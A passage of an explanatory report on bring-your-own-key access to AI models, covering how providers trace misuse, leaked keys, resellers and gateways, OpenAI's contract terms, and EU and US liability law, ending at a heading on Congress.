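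Phones will run better models, which makes the missing log a bigger concern. But open-weight models are improving too, and desktop computers will still run larger ones than phones can. For now, keeping everyone's private text to catch the few who misuse a small model does not seem worthwhile.

### Does a user's own key make tracing easier?

With a cloud model, the provider has both a log and an account. People disagree about whether misuse is easier to see, stop or trace when that account belongs to the user.

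Misuse is arguably easier to trace when users have their own keys, because they don't share the developer's account. Suppose a note-taking app's 50,000 users all use the developer's key and together make 100,000 requests a day. If one fraudster asks for 2,000 letters, the account's traffic rises by only 2 percent. The provider might flag the wording of the letters, but it couldn't tell which user had asked for them. If the fraudster used their own key, the provider would find 2,000 similar letters under one customer's account and could suspend that account alone.

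A user's key also lets the provider link what one person does in different apps. A fraudster might write letters in the note-taking app and collect pensioners' addresses with a research app. The provider would see both sets of requests under one account, whereas they would appear under two unrelated accounts if each developer used its own key.

But a careful developer can provide much of the same information. If the developer attaches OpenAI's recommended safety identifier to each request, OpenAI can pick out the one user behind the 2,000 letters. The developer may also have the user's email address and a history of what they did in the app. A user's own key therefore helps most when the developer would otherwise send no identifiers.

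Spreading the work over many accounts weakens the argument further. If 200 people each ask for ten letters a day with their own keys, no single account looks unusual. The developer might notice that an odd request had become popular if the requests pass through its server. The provider could notice only if it compares the text of requests from different customers. An account also doesn't prove who its holder is, because a fraudster can open one with false details or a stolen card, and open another after a suspension.

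Some people think user-held keys weaken control because the developer can no longer see what users do. If the app sends requests straight from the device, they bypass any checks on the developer's server. The provider's guardrails still apply, but they serve every app and so aren't tailored to any one of them. A homework app for children might refuse to discuss gambling, for example, while the provider allows adults to ask about it.

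The developer can keep those checks by building them into the app or sending requests through a relay. But it has less reason to do so when someone else pays the bill and the provider can't suspend the developer's account for a user's misuse. Whether the developer still has a duty to act depends on its contracts.

Even good checks in the app wouldn't stop a determined fraudster with their own key, who could use it in another app or write a short program to use it. But that person could have opened an account with the provider even if the homework app had never existed. When a developer leaves out checks, the app's ordinary users lose most, such as a child whose parent has pasted in a key.

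A user's key therefore helps a provider identify and stop one customer who misuses a model heavily, but it can make misuse harder to notice. A developer's key with an identifier for each user avoids most of this trade-off if the developer monitors its users' activity. App Attest and the fraud signal Apple offers with it can help a provider keep out bad traffic, but someone can still misuse a model through a genuine copy of an app.

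### When someone else has the key

Tracing by account works only if the account's owner sent the requests, but many keys leak. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 1,275,105 API keys and other secrets for AI services leaked on public GitHub in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2024. About 113,000 were keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider.

Some of the increase reflects more programming. The number of public code changes on GitHub rose by 43 percent in the same year, so leaks of AI secrets per change rose by about 27 percent. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. Its total also isn't a count of working keys. In a separate group of 24,008 secrets found in files that connect AI models to tools, only 2,117 were both unique and valid.

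Working keys can stay dangerous for years. GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

*Keys on Doormats* (2026) gives a much lower figure because it counted only valid keys exposed on popular websites. It examined 10 million sites and found 1,748 keys for 14 services, not all of them AI services. After the researchers warned the people responsible, about half of the exposed keys disappeared from the websites within two weeks. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable publicly exposed keys automatically or notify their owners.

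None of these counts separates users' keys from developers' keys, so they don't show which arrangement leaks more. But a user who pastes one key into five apps creates five more places it could leak from. Gateways are a risk too. *What the Middleman Delivers*, a 2026 study of relays for language models, cites an April 2026 security advisory about a flaw in how a BerriAI gateway checked keys.

A stolen API key can also lead investigators to the wrong person. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. It alleged that they had used API keys stolen from paying customers to make harmful images, and that some had sold this access to others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The keys identified the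 customers they were stolen from, so Microsoft needed other evidence to find the people who had used them.

The same could happen to someone who uses their own key in a note-taking app. A company may have staff who watch its bills for unexpected charges, but an individual may not check until the end of the month. Both would probably miss a ten-cent charge for letters.

### Resold access

The "illegal API resellers" in the NCSC's warning can hide a user without stealing a key, by opening accounts with a provider and passing on their customers' requests. The provider then sees the reseller's accounts, much as it sees a developer's account when thousands of people use an app. A developer usually wants to keep its account in good standing and can help find the user responsible for misuse, but a reseller that breaks the provider's rules has good reason not to keep records or hand them over.

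Many of its customers may have no harmful purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examines deceptive claims by such services about the models they supply, explains why researchers might use these services. Providers don't sell access in every region, and their prices can be too high for students or individual researchers. Unofficial services claim to offer the same models at a discount and without the regional limits. But a buyer may get a different model from the one they paid for, and the reseller can read whatever they send.

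Shutting down one reseller's account would cut off these customers along with any attackers, and both could move to another reseller. The organisation under attack may be more likely to notice the misuse. According to Martin, the NCSC says the current attack software is noisy and so easy to detect, but warns that future versions may be stealthier.

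## What do the contracts say about who is responsible?

Under OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement, a customer may not "resell or lease access to its Account", so resellers break a promise they made when they opened their accounts. An app developer who accepts the same agreement also promises to take responsibility for what the app's users do with the model. When users bring their own keys, each user makes that promise to OpenAI instead, and the developer may have made no promise to OpenAI.

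### What a developer promises a provider

The agreement allows customers to build OpenAI's models into their own apps and offer those apps to the public, but the customer is "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account", including what the app's users do through it. The customer also has to judge whether the model's answers are accurate enough for the app's purpose.

If someone brings a claim against OpenAI over the customer's app, or over a use that broke the agreement, the customer has to cover the damages and legal costs, an obligation called an indemnity. OpenAI indemnifies its customers in return, mostly against claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property.

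Indemnities have no upper limit. For most other claims, neither side owes more than the customer paid in the previous twelve months. At the price assumed earlier, the note-taking app's 50,000 users would cost the developer about $3,650 a year, so the developer could normally recover no more than that from OpenAI if the service went wrong, and usually nothing for lost profits.

If an end user breaks the agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer is slow. This works well for a company whose employees have ChatGPT accounts, but OpenAI can't suspend an account in a developer's note-taking app. If the developer does nothing and hasn't sent safety identifiers, OpenAI's main remaining option is to limit or suspend the developer.

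Customers must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November. OpenAI forbids fraud and scams, for example. It also forbids tools that give people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. A button that summarises what a doctor said should be allowed, but one marked "Should I change my dose?" would probably break the rule.

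According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), Anthropic bars the use of Claude in regions it doesn't support. Since 12 November, Anthropic's policy has explicitly applied this ban to any business incorporated or headquartered in such a region, and to any business controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Anthropic called the update a clarification of its existing policy.

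That rule is hard for a small developer to apply to its app's users. A developer can guess a user's country from their IP address, but someone who makes a free note-taking app has no reason to ask who owns a user's employer. If the user has their own Anthropic account, Anthropic can ask them directly.

### When the user is the customer

Someone who creates an OpenAI key and pastes it into the app becomes the customer under the agreement. They are responsible for all activity under the account, everything sent to the model and how they use its answers. They also indemnify OpenAI. OpenAI wrote the agreement for organisations, so it is poorly suited to an individual using the app with a page of medical notes.

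The user is also responsible for text they have never read. When they press "Summarise", the app adds the developer's instructions to the notes and sends the whole request to OpenAI under the user's key. If a careless developer's instructions break OpenAI's policies, the breach happens in the user's account. If a bug sends the same notes a thousand times, the user pays for those requests.

The less a customer spends, the lower the cap on OpenAI's liability. A person who presses the button twice a day, at a hundredth of a cent each time, spends about seven cents a year. That is normally the most OpenAI could owe them, although consumer law may not allow a company to limit its liability so far.

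In exchange, OpenAI makes some commitments directly to the user. It promises not to use customers' content to improve its services unless they agree, and otherwise to use it only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. If the app uses the developer's key instead, OpenAI makes these commitments to the developer. They bind only OpenAI, so if the app's relay keeps a copy of the notes, the user's protection depends on the developer's own terms.

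Some of OpenAI's rules are also aimed at people who may never have accepted them. The ban on offering unlicensed advice, for example, is aimed at whoever builds or offers the tool. Suppose a developer with no OpenAI account releases an app with the "Should I change my dose?" button and asks users for their own keys. Only the users have accepted OpenAI's policies, and they didn't build the tool. OpenAI could still block the requests or suspend the users, who would lose access because of the developer's decision.

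Most developers will have opened an OpenAI account to test their apps, and so will have accepted its policies. OpenAI could perhaps suspend that account. This would stop the developer's own testing, but the app would keep working for users who had supplied their own keys.

### May a user paste a key into an app?

All of this assumes that OpenAI lets people use their keys this way, but its position has never been entirely clear. In an early reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI's "bring your own key" policy*, staff said that users may not share their keys with others, "including via bring-your-own-key applications". They cited security and promised to clarify the rule in the documentation.

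The 2025 agreement has no such sentence. It forbids customers to "buy, sell, or transfer API keys from, to, or with a third party", and a separate clause forbids sharing login details between several users. The current usage policies don't mention API keys, so whether BYOK is allowed depends largely on what "transfer" means.

In the ordinary sense of "transfer", a user who pastes a key into a website transfers a working copy of it. But the word comes straight after "buy" and "sell", which suggests that OpenAI was thinking of people who trade in keys. A user who pastes a key into an app also keeps the key, goes on paying for it and can cancel it at any time, so this is closer to lending than to selling.

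Whether a user has transferred a key also depends on the app's design. If the key stays on the user's device and goes only to OpenAI, as it does in Visual Studio, no third party holds it, so the user does not seem to have transferred it. If a developer stores the key on its server, another company has a copy that it could use without asking. A relay that uses the key for one call and then discards it falls between these two cases. Microsoft, Raycast and Cloudflare openly accept OpenAI keys, and OpenAI probably doesn't think that every customer who gives them one is breaking its terms.

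A wrong guess could be expensive, because the agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but a customer who breaks its restrictions, including the one on transferring keys, loses that protection. OpenAI may also suspend the account. The user bears both risks, even though the developer designed the app and added the field for entering the key.

A Japanese case shows how little guidance developers get. In *Terms of Service question about a "Bring Your Own API Key" (BYOK)*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a company that makes booking software for small fitness studios describes a plan for each studio to supply its own key. The company would encrypt the key, store it on its server and use it only for that studio's requests. It says that Anthropic approved this design, while OpenAI's support staff thought that storing the key amounted to sharing it and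 advised against it. The company asked Google for a definite answer because two earlier threads on the subject seemed to have gone unanswered.

This is one company's account of what support staff told it, and a support reply doesn't change a contract. But if the account is accurate, a developer can't easily satisfy both providers with one design. Anthropic apparently wanted the key on the server and never in the user's browser, whereas OpenAI objected to having it on the server. The company that gave this account also believed a Google warning against BYOK was about keys stored in browsers.

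For now, the safer way to comply with OpenAI's terms is to keep a user's OpenAI key on the user's device. A developer who wants to store users' keys on a server should get OpenAI's agreement in writing rather than rely on other companies' practice of storing them that way.

In its forum reply, OpenAI also said it was considering ways for users to sign in to a service "without sharing their actual API key". The subscription sign-in that OpenAI began testing in September 2026 does roughly that. The app never receives a key, so the argument about transfers doesn't arise, but OpenAI has to approve the app first.

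### Approval for routers and gateways

OpenAI once reviewed every app. According to the changelog in its usage policies, in 2021 it had detailed requirements for particular kinds of app, including a ban on tools that generated tweets. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it dropped the requirement to register apps. From then on it used automated and manual checks to find violations.

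On 21 October 2026, OpenAI brought back an approval requirement for services that let third parties reach its models directly. Since 20 November, anyone who runs such a service, including a "model-access intermediary platform", has needed OpenAI's "prior review and approval". An app doesn't need approval merely because it uses a model to power its own features, but according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), it still has to follow the rest of the policies.

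EconoTimes reports that OpenAI named model routers and AI gateways as examples. Approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address what they find and coordinate enforcement. OpenAI says it wants safeguards to be consistent wherever people access its models. The policy doesn't list the tests a service has to pass or set a deadline for OpenAI's decision.

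Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the change, explains OpenAI's reasoning in more detail. OpenAI described two layers of protection. It trains the first into the model, so it works wherever the model is used. The second is made up of the systems and people around the model that, for example, monitor use and investigate abuse. A gateway can weaken the second layer because thousands of its users may look like a single customer to OpenAI. If the gateway sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can tell those users apart without learning who they are.

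Huxiu takes the duty to coordinate enforcement to mean that someone banned from one gateway should not be able to use another. Anonymous codes would make this difficult, because OpenAI can't match them if two gateways each invent their own code for the same person. The gateways would have to share something the person uses at both, such as an email address or a payment card, so competitors would be exchanging information about their customers.

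The commentary's main example is b.ai, a gateway that Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron cryptocurrency network, launched in May 2026. By early July it had passed two million users, who can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu concludes that b.ai will have to change a great deal or give up OpenAI's models. That may be too strong, because a blockchain address is a code that identifies an account without naming its owner, and b.ai could send OpenAI a version of it. Keeping banned users out would be harder, since they can create new addresses in seconds.

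Huxiu cites a study in which researchers bought access to 28 paid relays and collected 400 free ones. Nine of them inserted malicious code into the model's answers, 17 tried to use cloud login details that the researchers had left as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. Approval could help customers avoid relays like these, but a relay that steals from its customers won't apply, so OpenAI will still have to find and block it.

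Huxiu also thinks OpenAI wants to protect its revenue. Some relays get their capacity from pools of stolen or shared accounts and sell it for 5 to 30 percent of the official price. The same policy update tightened OpenAI's rules against using its models' output to train substitutes, and a gateway that keeps its customers' conversations would have plenty of training material. These motives are compatible with a concern for safety, but they give OpenAI reasons to reject a gateway that isn't dangerous. OpenAI told customers that it would base enforcement decisions on documented conduct and risk, and that it would reconsider a restriction if a service changed its practices. Its policy also allows appeals.

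#### Does the rule cover services that use customers' own keys?

Cloudflare and Kilo run gateways that can forward requests on a customer's own key or subscription. They could argue that they don't give anyone access to OpenAI's models, because each customer already has an account. OpenAI also has less reason to worry, since it can see whose account each request comes from. But OpenAI's policy has no exception for customers' own keys, and the company named AI gateways as a typical case, so a cautious operator would apply.

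It is also unclear which apps are exempt. The note-taking app clearly is, regardless of whose key it uses, because its users get a summary and never write to the model directly. An app with a chat window and a menu of models is harder to classify. Chat is one of its features, but users who can choose a model and type anything to it have almost direct access. If OpenAI exempts every such app, a reseller can avoid the rule by adding a chat window, but if it exempts none, many ordinary assistants will need approval.

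OpenAI would also need a way to enforce the rule against a gateway that has no OpenAI account of its own. It could block the gateway's traffic or warn the customers whose keys the gateway uses. Huxiu assumes that OpenAI can enforce the rule even against gateways that buy its models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, but those gateways contract with Amazon or Microsoft, so OpenAI would depend on the terms those companies pass on to them.

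### How can Apple and Google enforce rules without logs?

Apple and Google also attach acceptable-use rules to the models they supply with their systems. Apple's rules apply to developers who use the Foundation Models framework. Chrome users have to accept Google's policy on prohibited uses before a website can use the Prompt API, a requirement Mozilla has complained about.

Apple and Google can't search for violations as OpenAI can, because they have no record of what an app sent to the on-device model. The guardrails block some requests, but they can't detect whether an app that requests a threatening letter is meant for novelists or blackmailers.

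Apple's best opportunity to detect forbidden uses is its review of apps before they enter the App Store. A reviewer can try the app and read the developer's description, which should catch an app that openly advertises something forbidden. But a dishonest developer who keeps the app's prompts on a server could swap in a forbidden one after the review.

After release, Apple has to rely on complaints from users, victims and researchers. When a complaint arrives, its staff can install the app on a phone with the same version of the model and try to reproduce what happened. This lets them test whether the app's own instructions break the rules, but it doesn't show them what a particular user typed.

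If Apple finds a violation, it can remove the app from the store and end the developer's membership. People who already have the app may be able to keep using it, and the model will still work. Apple has more control over apps that use Private Cloud Compute, because those requests need Apple's servers. Google can similarly remove Android apps from its Play store.

Websites are the hardest case because Google doesn't review a site before it uses the Prompt API. The visitor accepted the policy but may not know what instructions the site sends to the model. A visitor could therefore break Google's rules by pressing a button, much as a user can break OpenAI's rules through an app that holds their key. Without a log, Google would rarely find out. Its policy may be most useful to Google after something goes wrong, as evidence that it had forbidden the use.

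### Who answers for the summary?

Who is responsible under the contracts depends on how the note-taking app gets its model. The table applies the contracts to the fraudster who uses "Summarise" to write letters to pensioners.

| | Developer's key | User's key | Platform runtime on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepted the model supplier's terms | Developer | User, who here is the fraudster | Developer |
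| Who answers to the supplier for the letters | Developer, even if it knew nothing about them | The fraudster | Developer, if the app was built for this or invites it |
| Whom the supplier can act against | The developer, or one user if the developer sends identifiers | The fraudster | The developer, through the app store |
| Whether OpenAI has to approve the app | No | No | No, because OpenAI isn't involved |

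In a fraud case, the result is fairest when the fraudster used their own key, because the person who wrote the letters also broke the contract. OpenAI has a better chance of collecting when the fraudster used the developer's key, since a company with a product to protect is easier to find and more likely to pay than a fraudster with a false name.

Responsibility for an honest mistake, though, depends on whose key the app uses. Suppose the model leaves the dose of a medicine out of a summary of a patient's notes, and the patient takes too much. Under the developer's key, OpenAI's agreement makes the developer "solely responsible" for using the answer and for checking that it is accurate enough. This is sensible, because the developer wrote the instructions and could have tested them on a hundred sets of notes. Under the user's key, the same clause gives that duty to the patient, who wanted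 a summary to avoid rereading the notes.

The patient's agreement with OpenAI doesn't release the developer from responsibility, but it doesn't give the patient a claim against the developer either. Whether the patient has one depends on the app's own terms. A developer that wants to treat users fairly could promise in those terms to test its instructions and to pay for requests that its own bugs cause. OpenAI's agreement neither prevents nor requires such promises.

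If the phone's own model makes a mistake, an update from Apple may have caused it. But Apple advises developers to retest their prompts, which in practice leaves them to catch the mistake.

The answer also changes if a clinic uses the app. OpenAI's customers must sign a separate healthcare addendum before they process "Protected Health Information", a US legal term for records that healthcare providers and insurers hold. The term covers a doctor's notes about a patient, but usually not the patient's own notes. If the developer holds the OpenAI account, it can sign the addendum once for all the clinics it serves. If a doctor uses a personal key instead, the doctor needs the addendum and may not learn this from the app.

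These contracts settle who repays whom among the companies and their customers. The pensioner who receives a fraudulent letter has signed none of them, so any claim the pensioner has must come from the law.

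## Who is legally responsible when something goes wrong?

In the earlier examples, the pensioner who loses money to a fraudulent letter and the patient who takes too much medicine because a summary left out the dose might both want to sue. In the EU, any compensation would come from laws other than the AI Act, above all the new Product Liability Directive. The AI Act requires companies to take precautions, and public authorities enforce it, but it doesn't compensate people who are harmed. The United States has no general federal equivalent of either law, so injured people there rely mostly on state law while Congress considers several bills.

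### Who has which role under the AI Act?

The AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A system is what people use, such as the note-taking app with its "Summarise" button. The table follows the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act that includes the July 2026 changes.

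| Role | Who has it | In the note-taking app, on the developer's OpenAI key |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market | OpenAI |
| Provider of a system | Whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name | The app's developer |
| Downstream provider | A system provider whose system integrates a model, whether its own or another company's | The app's developer |
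| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity | A clinic that uses the app; nobody, if a patient uses it at home |

A company can be a provider even if it is based outside the EU or gives its product away.

The exception for personal use depends on what someone does with the app, not on who pays for the model. A patient who summarises their own notes has no duties as a deployer, even if they supply the API key, but a doctor who uses a personal key to summarise patients' notes at work is a deployer. The exception covers only the person using the app, so the developer keeps its own duties even when all its users are private individuals.

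Under the EU's AI Act, model providers must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its limits, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A system provider's duties depend mostly on what the system is for. The developer of an ordinary chat app, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although other parts have been delayed.

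The Act's heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The July amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively. The amended Act also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product rules already give equal protection and companies can skip the duplicate duties.

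A note-taking app with a "Summarise" button probably isn't high-risk. An app that recommends a dose is more likely to be, because EU law usually treats software that guides treatment as a medical device.

### Does a user's key change who the provider is?

A developer whose users bring their own keys might hope to avoid these duties. The Act describes a downstream provider's model as either the provider's own or "provided by another entity based on contractual relations". In this case, the contract for the model is between the user and OpenAI, and the developer may have no contract with OpenAI.

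This argument probably fails. The definition of a downstream provider begins with "a provider of an AI system", and the developer is one because they developed the system and supply it under their own name, whoever pays for the model. The phrase about contracts doesn't specify who must have signed them, and it follows the words "regardless of whether", which suggests that legislators wanted to include every source of a model.

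Even if the developer won this argument, it would still be a system provider, just not a "downstream" one. The label is useful because the Commission says model providers must give their documentation to downstream system providers. Without it, a developer could have all the duties of a system provider but a weaker claim to the information it needs to meet them. In practice this may not matter much, since OpenAI publishes a good deal about its models and most developers have an account for testing.

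A better argument is that the developer never supplied an AI system, because the app can't generate anything without a key. Perhaps the maker of a BYOK app doesn't supply the user's AI, just as the maker of an email program doesn't run the user's mailbox. This is plausible for an app with only an empty chat window and a box for the address of any model, but much less so for "Summarise", where the developer wrote the instructions, designed the button and described in the app store what it does. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is also judged from the provider's instructions and sales material, all of which come from the developer here.

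The developer is probably the provider of the summarising system, because there is no other obvious candidate. OpenAI may not know that the button exists, and the patient hasn't put anything on the market. A regulator is unlikely to accept that an app has no provider just because its users pay for the model.

Lawyers' general advice is similar. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that integrates a general-purpose model into its own system is unlikely to have the model provider's duties, but must follow any rules for system providers. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also treats the two roles as separate, each with its own duties. The European Commission's help pages for the Act describe an AI agent as typically a model plus an interface, which together make a system. These sources cover integration in general and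 don't discuss users' keys, so applying them to BYOK is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the transparency duties. An open-source chat app that lets users enter their own key would therefore still have to make clear that they are talking to AI.

Banned practices matter most for image apps. The July amendment added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as its start date. A developer can break the ban without intending such images if the app's design makes them a foreseeable and repeatable result and the app lacks adequate safeguards, including ways to correct observed or reported misuse.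 If requests go straight from the user's device to the model provider, the developer doesn't see them. It would be sensible to give victims an easy way to report images, and to build a filter into the app instead of assuming that the model provider has one.

### Is a platform owner a model provider, a system provider or both?

An operating system vendor is usually the provider of both the model and the AI systems that use it. Apple supplies its current models as its own, and the EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes companies that have a model developed for them, so Apple is still the models' provider even though Google helped build them. Apple is also the provider of Siri and Writing Tools, which use the models and carry Apple's name.

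What Apple supplies is less obvious when another company's app calls the on-device model. The developer gets more than a set of weights, because Apple's framework also manages the conversation and applies guardrails. This seems to fit the Act's category of a "general-purpose AI system", which is based on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, "both for direct use as well as for integration in other AI systems". On that reading, Apple provides one system and the note-taking app's developer builds another on top of it, so Apple's role doesn't replace the developer's.

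The same reasoning applies to browsers. Google provides the model behind the Prompt API in Chrome, while Microsoft provided the one it tested in Edge. A commercial website with a summarise button would be one system running on two companies' models, so its operator would need information from both. But when an app uses Anthropic's package to reach Claude through Apple's framework, Anthropic is the model provider, because Apple contributes only the format of the request.

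A small model on a phone might not count as general-purpose at all. The European Commission uses a test of whether a model can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 3 billion parameters, like Apple's standard on-device one, the threshold works out at

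10^23 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 × 10^12 tokens,

or 5.6 trillion. Recent small models often exceed that. Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would put the version with 3 billion parameters at about three times the threshold. Apple's model may well pass too, but its size alone doesn't settle the matter. If it didn't pass, Apple would have no duties as the provider of that model, but it would still provide Siri, and the app's developer would still provide the app.

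Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who retrains an open-weight model before shipping it in an app becomes a model provider only if the modification is large. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original model. Few app developers come near that, and writing a prompt doesn't change the model.

A developer can also take on more duties by changing what a general-purpose system is for. Under *Recital 84* in the Act's preamble (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), other companies can, in certain conditions, become the provider of a high-risk system. A developer who turns the phone's general text generator into a tool for setting insulin doses can't reasonably expect Apple to meet the duties for that use.

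### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Injured people can claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must write into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December, which many summaries still give. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

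The new Directive expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble gives operating systems, apps and AI systems as examples (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*) and treats a software developer as the manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*). The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the developer was careless.

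A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts look at how the manufacturer presented it, how people could be expected to use it, and who it was for. One wrong sentence doesn't automatically make a chatbot defective, but an app that advertises itself as a guide to medicines is much more likely to be found defective for the same sentence.

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover money lost to fraud, so the pensioner would have to rely on other national law. The most obvious person to sue is the fraudster. A user whose buggy app sends the same notes a thousand times can't use the Directive to recover the bill either.

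#### Who pays when the model is a component?

The developer of a defective app is liable for the whole product, including a defective component, and the component's manufacturer can be liable as well. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, which describes a cloud model behind a "Summarise" button well.

Component liability depends on whether the component was added "within the manufacturer's control", the manufacturer here being the app developer. The Directive's definition of control includes connections that someone else makes if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" them. When a user pastes in an OpenAI key, the user makes the connection, but the developer built the key field and listed OpenAI as an option, which looks like consent. The Directive therefore deals with BYOK more clearly than the AI Act does, because its definition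 doesn't depend on a contract between the developer and OpenAI.

The case against the developer is weaker if the user enters the address of a model they have altered themselves. The developer agreed to let users connect a model, but it could not have tested that one. But courts can consider the other products that people can be expected to use with an app, so a developer who invites any model should expect some bad ones.

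OpenAI or Apple can defend itself by proving that the fault lies in the app's design. It has a good defence if, for example, the developer's prompt told the model to give short answers without warnings. If both the app and the model were at fault, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, which can then try to recover a share from the other. This helps a patient if the developer has no money.

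An app store is liable only if it presents an app in a way that would make an average consumer think the store itself supplied it, and then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it usually exempts a hobbyist who publishes a BYOK app for free, but not a company that gives one away to attract customers.

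#### When an update causes the defect

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a product was probably safe when they supplied it. The Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from a software update, a connected service, or the lack of an update needed for safety, if that cause was within the manufacturer's control. If an Apple update installed a faulty on-device model, Apple could not avoid liability just by showing that the phone was sold with a safe one.

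The app's developer may be liable for the same update, although it had no part in it. By building on Apple's model, the developer arguably consented to Apple's updates, and it can still update its own app. Liability is harsh on a developer who can't refuse the new model or bring back the old one, but the developer, unlike a patient, can test its prompts against a beta, turn the feature off or move to another model.

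Companies can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That will rarely help with invented answers, because they are a well-known fault. Pandey and colleagues found them in Apple's on-device model too.

#### Contracts can't take the claim away

Companies can't exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract, and Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to remember this when they revise their terms. The cap in OpenAI's agreement, which might be seven cents for a light user who supplies their own key, therefore wouldn't limit that user's claim under the Directive for an injury. If an injured patient is also the customer, a court would probably refuse to let OpenAI use the customer's indemnity to recover the compensation from them, because that would cancel the claim.

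Indemnities still matter between companies. For example, OpenAI might compensate a patient and then claim the money back from the app's developer under their contract. The Directive leaves such claims to national law.

#### Proving it without a log

Someone who makes a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the company only has to disclose evidence it has. Apple keeps no record of the requests apps send to its on-device model, so it would have no such records to disclose and probably wouldn't face the presumption for failing to produce them.

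The Directive also lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This presumption was meant for products like AI, but the claimant still needs some evidence of what the app displayed, such as a saved answer or a screenshot.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised parts of national law on claims over AI. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, it formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 and has not proposed a replacement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to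 one AI product. For now, a claim that someone was careless depends on each member state's law.

### The law in the United States

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts, which have long disagreed about whether software is a product. One federal ruling is especially relevant to apps that use someone else's model. In May 2025 a judge in Florida let Megan Garcia continue a lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the case or an appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

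A trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a user can at least begin a case against a model's supplier without a contract with that supplier. Many states hold a component maker liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and that caused the defect. A company that offers the same model to every app has a fairly strong argument that it took no such part. Its position is weaker if it helped design the feature that caused the harm.

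The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming, without evidence, that its service worked like a real lawyer.

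Section 5 of the FTC Act applies regardless of who pays for the model. A developer who promised users of a BYOK app that "your notes never touch our servers" would be deceiving them if the notes passed through its relay. So would a developer who claimed that a health app was as accurate as a doctor without testing it. But the FTC acts for the public, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover money for victims.

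#### What Congress might change

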